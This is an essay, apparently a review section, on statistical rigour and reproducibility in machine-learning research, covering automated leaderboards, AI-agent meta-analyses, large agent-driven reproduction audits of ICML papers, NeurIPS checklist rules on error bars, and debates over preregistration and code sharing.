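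Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often graph-learning papers report a worse score for a method than one already on record. Graph learning makes predictions about networks of connected items, such as molecules or citations. Ritzert's software collected 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a score that already existed for the same method when the paper came out.

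That figure probably exaggerates the problem. The average paper has about 31 results, and Ritzert didn't correct for multiple tests. If each result had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 54% of papers would have at least one. The share of individual results that fell short, 16.8%, is a better measure. It is still somewhat inflated, because the best of several earlier scores is partly due to luck. Ritzert also counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation, which inflates the share further.

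The shortfalls were often large. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the best result on that dataset.

### Collecting results automatically

For years, researchers looked up published scores on Papers with Code, a website that volunteers helped to maintain. It shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, although its data remain public. *Reviving Papers with Code*, by an employee of the AI company Hugging Face who posts as nielz_r, describes a replacement for which AI agents read papers and build leaderboards, and one person checks the results.

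Language models can now copy numbers from tables almost perfectly. Ritzert gave the same ten papers to six models. Excluding one dataset with inconsistent units, their outputs differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons. Matching each number to the right method, dataset and metric is harder.

Three projects measured how often software extracts the complete result correctly. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) recorded 3,568 results from 43 machine-learning papers by hand and tested several models against them. Ritzert checked the graph-learning software on ten papers. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system for automated meta-analysis that tracks which study, population, outcome and time point each number belongs to. In the table, precision is the share of extracted results that are correct, recall is the share of true results that the software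 found, and F1 combines the two.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timmer and colleagues, best model with a list of possible labels | 47% | 52% | 49% |
| Timmer and colleagues, best model without the list | 37% | 28% | 30% |
| Ritzert | 99% | 64% | 78% |
| Xie and colleagues | not given | not given | 86% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems. Timmer and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025 and required six fields to match exactly, including whether a result belonged to a baseline or to the paper's own method. The best model scored 93% on the numbers alone. Ritzert's software rejects doubtful results, which raises precision and lowers recall. Low recall is acceptable in a synthesis if the missing results are a random sample, but software may be more likely to miss results from papers with unusual layouts or experiments.

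Even accurate extraction can't recover details that papers leave out. Park and colleagues had two researchers check 40 of their records, and each field was correct in 86% to 100% of them. Yet half of all the records lacked the number of examples in the prompt and 30% lacked the prompting method, mostly because the papers didn't report them. Collecting the records took a day and cost less than $500, while doing it by hand would have taken an estimated 350 hours.

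Finding the papers is a separate problem. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) found in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* that most leading models extracted data well when experts supplied the papers and instructions. When the models searched for papers themselves, they missed some references and invented others.

### A meta-analysis that updates itself

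Some AI systems now carry out every step of a meta-analysis. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) uses several AI agents to search databases, select papers, extract data, calculate effect sizes and fit a random-effects model. In the fullest published example, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) ask whether people and generative AI perform better together than either does alone. They registered their rules in advance. AI agents then followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and included 420 papers, which supplied 1,955 effect sizes. The agents repeat the search on a schedule and add new studies to the analysis.

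People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.53 and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.61. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. I² was about 93% for both comparisons, so the averages are a poor guide to the effect in any particular job.

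The second estimate is slightly too negative, because the better of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. With 50 people in each group, the bias would be at most about 0.08, too small to explain the result. The first estimate may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern, with values of 0.64 and −0.23, in an earlier meta-analysis they did by hand on almost entirely different studies and mostly older kinds of AI.

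To check the agents' work, Vaccaro and colleagues used a model from another company to review samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. With no errors in 30 papers, the true share of papers with an error could still be as high as about 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues also made small checks themselves and call for larger independent ones.

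*AutoAnalysis* meets the definition of a meta-analysis, but it studies people who use AI, which makes pooling easier. Each experiment normally recruits its own participants, so the experiments don't share a test set, and the standard deviation usually describes differences between people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same advantages, and it takes only one effect size from each experiment so that the effect sizes are independent. Comparisons of machine-learning methods seldom have either advantage.

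### Which questions have had a usable answer

Pooled studies give the clearest answers about large differences that researchers measured within each study. Chain-of-thought prompting helped earlier models far more with mathematics than with most other tasks, and people did better with AI than without it. The Kaggle result is usable because each competition had a second set of test data, so researchers could check the public ranking directly.

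Pooled averages of raw performance, such as the 80% for sentiment classifiers, have been much less useful because they depend on which datasets are included. Pooled studies have also been unable to show which of several closely matched methods is best. In pruning, differences in tuning and set-up can be as large as the differences between methods. Leaderboards don't solve this, because they record the best score anyone has reached, which depends partly on how many people have tried. In Ritzert's collection, two families of graph-learning methods led on 47% and 39% of the datasets, but these figures don't show which family would do better if researchers put equal effort into both.

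None of these syntheses measures whether batch normalisation helps or by how much, which was Henderson and Brunskill's example. As with chain-of-thought prompting, many papers test a network with and without the technique. But those results are usually in ablation studies, which Ritzert's software skips and most earlier leaderboard datasets omit. Timmer and colleagues recorded them, but for only 43 papers.

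## What the field has adopted, and the arguments over it

Reviewers can include a comparison in a meta-analysis only if its authors ran it several times, reported how much the scores varied and published enough for others to check the results. Most authors now share some code, but far fewer seem to report uncertainty in a form others can use.

### How common each practice is

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues provide the best recent figures on shared code in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They used a language-model agent to compare 100 randomly sampled empirical papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, with their code. Detailed counts of how papers handle uncertainty come from medical AI. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) covers 46 papers, and *False Promises in Medical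 Imaging AI?* (2025) covers papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing.

| Practice | Share of papers | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Release any code | 87% | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Release code for every result the agent traced | 8% | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Report any measure of uncertainty | 61% | Surgical AI |
| Report any measure of uncertainty | Under 50% | MICCAI 2023 |
| Clearly report variation between runs | 2% | Surgical AI |
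| Give confidence intervals | 2% | Surgical AI |
| Give confidence intervals, among papers that report uncertainty | 12% (classification), 1% (segmentation) | MICCAI 2023 |
| Give significance tests | 2% | Surgical AI |

With 100 papers, the 95% interval is 79% to 92% for the 87% figure and 4% to 15% for the 8% figure. The 8% may be too low, because the agent could have overlooked existing code. However, when eleven researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies it had reported between papers and code, they judged only 10% wrong or trivial.

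The medical figures may not apply to other fields, such as reinforcement learning, where three or five runs are usual. But unclear labels would cause trouble in any field. Ten of the 46 surgical papers used ± without defining it, and 17 of the 21 papers with a standard deviation did not explain how it was calculated.

Evidence that the field has adopted effect sizes, rliable-style intervals, variance decomposition and meta-analysis comes from individual examples rather than measured rates of use. Several teams have published variance components or pooled estimates, but most of those papers are about evaluation itself, so evaluation specialists probably use these methods much more than researchers who propose new algorithms do.

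The evidence on AI laboratories' own reports is also informal. The newsletter article *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that laboratories have begun to put error bars on their charts, but these almost always show standard errors. A bar of one standard error to either side covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will be overconfident.

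Two large projects in 2026 used AI agents to test whether published results reproduce. One, by the research-review company SAI, examined all 168 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), 104 of the papers had open code. SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers, or 8%. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports the same eight as a share of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, which gives 9%.

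The second project was a 19-day public event run by the company Hugging Face. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%.

These rates understate how many results are correct. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered early participants $20 of computing credit, far too little to repeat a large experiment. An automated judge checked the results. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it.

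Code can also run without errors after the experiment has changed. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) altered seeds, data splits, software versions or the number of cross-validation folds in research repositories, then ran each repository's own checks. The checks caught 2 of 23 changes (95% interval about 2% to 27%). The sample is small, but the result suggests that a successful test run is weak evidence that the experiment still matches the paper.

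### What conferences ask of authors

Pineau and colleagues ran a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS 2019 that combined code sharing, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. In their report, as quoted by Hullman, they observed that most sciences routinely quantify uncertainty but that "statistical analysis is seldom conducted in ML research".

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader checklist that reused some wording from the earlier one. ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for language-processing conferences, drew heavily on the 2021 checklist for its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*.

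The NeurIPS question about statistics has grown since then. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, traces the changes. In 2021, the organisers asked only whether authors had reported error bars, for example over several random seeds. By 2024, they had added a long paragraph of instructions. NeurIPS kept almost the same wording for 2026, under which authors should:

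- give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims;
- state which sources of variation the bars cover, such as the data split or the initial weights;
- explain the calculation and its assumptions;
- say whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error;
- avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

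NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it. The organisers' example of a good justification is that error bars would have taken too much computation. Authors may also withhold proprietary code, and reviewers can't reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to its contribution.

If authors followed the rules, they would state what each ± means. The rules do not set a minimum number of runs or require an interval around the *difference* between two methods. Authors must explain how they chose hyperparameters, but they do not have to show that the baseline received as much tuning as the new method.

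*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows one way authors can answer the checklist. The paper reports averages over three seeds, and its authors acknowledge in the checklist that they give no error bars, intervals or tests. They could have published a rough standard deviation without running anything more, but readers at least know what is missing.

### A checklist for science that uses machine learning

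A political scientist who uses a model to study civil war needs different rules from someone who invents a training algorithm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, point out that an engineer deciding whether to deploy a model often needs only a rough idea of its performance, while a scientific claim can depend on a small difference between models. In 22 reviews from 17 fields, they counted 294 papers affected by leakage, the error they had found in the civil-war papers. They consider this a lower bound, since most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code.

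Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, responded with a checklist for such research. Nineteen researchers from computing, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences agreed on 32 questions in eight modules:

1. study goals
2. computational reproducibility
3. data quality
4. data preparation
5. modelling decisions
6. leakage
7. metrics and uncertainty
8. generalisability and limitations

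The first module of Kapoor and colleagues' checklist has no counterpart in Pineau and colleagues' checklist. It requires researchers to name the population their claim is about and explain why they chose it. Researchers introducing an algorithm can often treat its benchmark score as the claim, but those studying civil wars need to say which countries and years their conclusion covers. Kapoor and colleagues exclude typical NeurIPS papers from their checklist's scope, although they think parts of it could help with those papers too.

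### Whether checklists change practice

Kapoor and colleagues cite studies from 2006 and 2017 as evidence that checklists have improved reporting in other sciences. The evidence in machine learning is much weaker. In their review of reproducibility research, Raff and colleagues found that many articles propose ways to improve reproducibility without testing whether they work. Recht makes the same complaint about the NeurIPS checklist, which its organisers called experimental although they had no control group.

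Trends over time can't settle the question. One study used a GPT-5-based checker to look for objective errors in published papers. The average number of errors in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, as the checklist expanded. But more than half of the errors across all the papers in the study were mathematical, and questions about seeds and code would not prevent those. Papers may also have become longer or more complicated.

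Enforcement is a more likely weakness. Iversen and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check authors' answers against the code, because reading an unfamiliar codebase takes too long. An author can truthfully say that code is available even if it produces only some of the results.

A randomised experiment could measure the checklist's effect. NeurIPS (2026) already runs such experiments on its review process. The organisers could give two groups of authors different versions of the statistics question, then count the papers in each group that both report intervals and identify what varied.

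### Where replications and critiques can appear

Organised replication in machine learning began with a challenge at the ICLR conference in 2018. Volunteers tried to reproduce 95 papers, and Hullman reports that 32.7% of the attempts reproduced most of the work. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) is now an official NeurIPS track, with a programme on December 10, 2026. It accepted 16 papers, all previously reviewed and accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

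The reproducibility track also accepts critiques. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) had argued that conferences had no official way to correct misleading papers they had published. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch have since won an award there for a critique of min-p sampling, a rule for choosing a language model's next word. The code audit by Iversen and colleagues won the best-paper award.

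None of the 16 is titled as a systematic review or meta-analysis, so the track has not yet become the review venue Henderson and Brunskill proposed. Journals may suit such work better, since a full meta-analysis would be hard to fit into the nine pages NeurIPS allows. Journal papers can still reach a conference audience through the NeurIPS 2026 journal track, which features 88 papers, 64 of them from TMLR.

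### Cost, and gains too large to need statistics

The most common practical objection is that repeated training costs too much. According to SAI's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, the median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, but 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each. If these figures cover one run of each experiment, running everything five times would add about $36,000 for the median paper and more than $400,000 for each of the 17 most expensive ones.

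Researchers can save compute by repeating only the comparison that supports their main claim. If that still takes too much compute, they can limit the claim to the models they trained. NeurIPS asks authors to make claims that match how far their results are likely to generalise, so an acceptable reason for omitting error bars doesn't justify claiming that a method is better in general.

Recht argues that some results need no error bars. If a machine solves even one of only 15 hard mathematics problems on a test, that is already interesting, and readers can look at the answers. This is right for a claim that a machine can do something, but not for a claim that one machine does it better than another. If model A solves nine of the 15 problems and model B solves six, A leads by 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval, treating the scores as independent, runs from about −15 to 55.

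Recht also observes that the field's major advances, including the Adam optimiser and attention (a mechanism that lets a network weigh parts of its input), came from researchers' intuition rather than careful statistics. But other teams used these ideas for years in many settings, which tested them far more thoroughly than error bars in the first paper could have. A list of successes also leaves out the ideas that seemed equally promising and failed. For example, many of the large speedups claimed over AdamW shrank once Wen and colleagues tuned the baseline.

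A truly large gain does need fewer runs, but it needs an equally fair baseline.

### Stable rankings and fresh test data

Some researchers accept that scores are noisy but point out that rankings often stay the same. Evidence from Kaggle competitions supports this for reused test sets, and the smaller models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* kept the same order on every seed. But other rankings changed with the seed, the task or the scaffold.

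Both patterns follow from the distance between methods. Suppose ten methods have true averages spaced half a standard deviation apart. If each is run once, the best method will beat the worst more than 99.9% of the time, but two neighbours will come out in the right order only 64% of the time. The ranking as a whole will look stable, but the order of first and second place, which most papers make their claim about, will be little better than a guess.

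Keller Jordan raised a subtler objection in 2023, that variation between seeds may matter little on fresh test data. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every trained copy of a classifier has a true accuracy of 94%, but for any two copies there are 5% of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the copies' errors are otherwise independent, their scores on a test of n questions have a standard deviation of

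√(0.05/(2n))

For 10,000 questions, that is 0.16 percentage points. One copy may beat another by 0.3 points on this test without having a lasting advantage, and a new set of questions could easily reverse their order.

If this causes the variation, choosing the best of many seeds gains nothing, and users needn't worry that their copy of the model came from an unlucky seed. But researchers who compare two methods on the original test set still see chance differences in scores, so they need several runs or an interval that accounts for the noise.

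The argument also fails when some training runs go wrong, as they probably did in Yuan and Zobel's experiments. An agent that never learned to walk will still do badly on new episodes. Researchers can check whether some copies really are better than others by splitting the test set in half and seeing whether the copies that score well on one half also tend to score well on the other.

### What exact repetition can show

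Chris Drummond argued in 2009 that exact repetition proves little. The civil-war studies described earlier support this, since Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced every published ranking before they found the leakage that undermined those rankings.

The same case shows why researchers should share code anyway. Hullman notes that none of the leakage errors could be found from the text of the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan needed the original code and data to find the errors, correct them and rerun the analysis. SAI's audit found a similar problem in a paper whose method was advertised as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters. According to 程, 6.31% of the released model's parameters had been trained, about eight times as many.

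The main benefit of shared code is therefore that other researchers can inspect it and change the seed, the data or the baseline.

### Rules and rituals

Recht complains more broadly that statistics in research consists of arbitrary rules for gaining approval. Recht argues that regulators have a reason to require tests before they approve a drug, but that nobody has explained how the NeurIPS rules improve papers. Those rules require authors to describe the assumptions behind their error bars but let them keep their code secret. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), the only requirement Recht favours is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

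A reply on *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, agrees with Recht that significance tests are not the answer and that more statistics can give a false appearance of rigour. But it objects that Recht offers no other way to keep claims in line with the evidence. Without one, researchers can go on publishing error bars whose meaning readers can't identify.

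Recht asks why anyone should care how an author describes the spread of ten runs. One answer is that the standard deviation of ten runs is about 3.2 times the standard error, so readers need to know which one is reported. That justifies the rule about labels, even for someone who rejects the other rules.

Publishing the score of every run would address many of both sides' concerns. It fits Recht's preference for openness, takes a few lines in a data file, and lets readers calculate whichever interval or effect size they trust. It would also give meta-analysts the standard deviations they often lack.

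### Novelty and synthesis

Researchers have little reason to spend a year on a careful review if conferences and employers reward new methods. NeurIPS rejects this preference in principle, and under its 2026 reviewing guidelines a paper that provides new insight by evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". Authors can also submit a paper as a negative result.

However, a negative result must meet a high standard. It must contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. A careful study showing that a moderately popular technique gains 0.1 points instead of the claimed 0.8 might do neither, even though a meta-analysis needs such results to avoid bias.

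Incentives outside the conferences may matter more. 机器之心 reports that researchers at leading laboratories now read few conference papers but that their employers still use those papers to decide whom to hire. So a paper can advance its author's career even if nobody relies on its findings. One commenter on Hullman's post quoted a friend's view that irreproducible papers do little harm, because nobody in machine learning believes a claim until several laboratories have reproduced it. The commenter said this would be more reassuring if promotion committees cared as much about reproduction as about publication.

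### Why psychology's reforms have spread less

Psychologists faced a similar crisis earlier, and many now preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This limits their freedom to choose the exclusions or measures that give the result they want. Hullman, who later co-wrote a longer comparison of the two fields, sees an equivalent freedom in machine learning, where researchers adjust settings whose effects they don't fully understand and rerun the program, perhaps without realising that they are selecting favourable results.

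Preregistration has probably spread less in machine learning partly because researchers already rely on separate test data to keep them from tailoring their analysis to the results. This works well in competitions, where the organisers withhold the test answers, but less well in ordinary research because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, the researcher usually has access to the whole dataset while building the model.

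The pace of the work is another likely reason. A psychologist may collect data once, after months of preparation, while a machine-learning researcher may run dozens of small experiments in a week and change the plan after each one. Outside pressure is also weaker. A commenter on Hullman's post suggested that journalists take more interest in a doubtful claim about human honesty than in an unreliable comparison of two algorithms. Supporters of preregistration also disagree about making it compulsory, and Gelman, whom Recht quotes, finds it valuable but would not require it.

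Psychology's reforms have not solved every problem either. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams fully reproduced 58% when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. Both rates are well above the 8 to 12% in the ICML projects. However, those projects relied on AI agents, and repeating a statistical analysis usually takes much less computation than training a neural network.

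Preregistration is most practical in machine learning when researchers already know which comparison they want to make. Ning and colleagues knew this when they preregistered their study of AI-written programs, so readers can trust that they did not choose their main tests after seeing the results.
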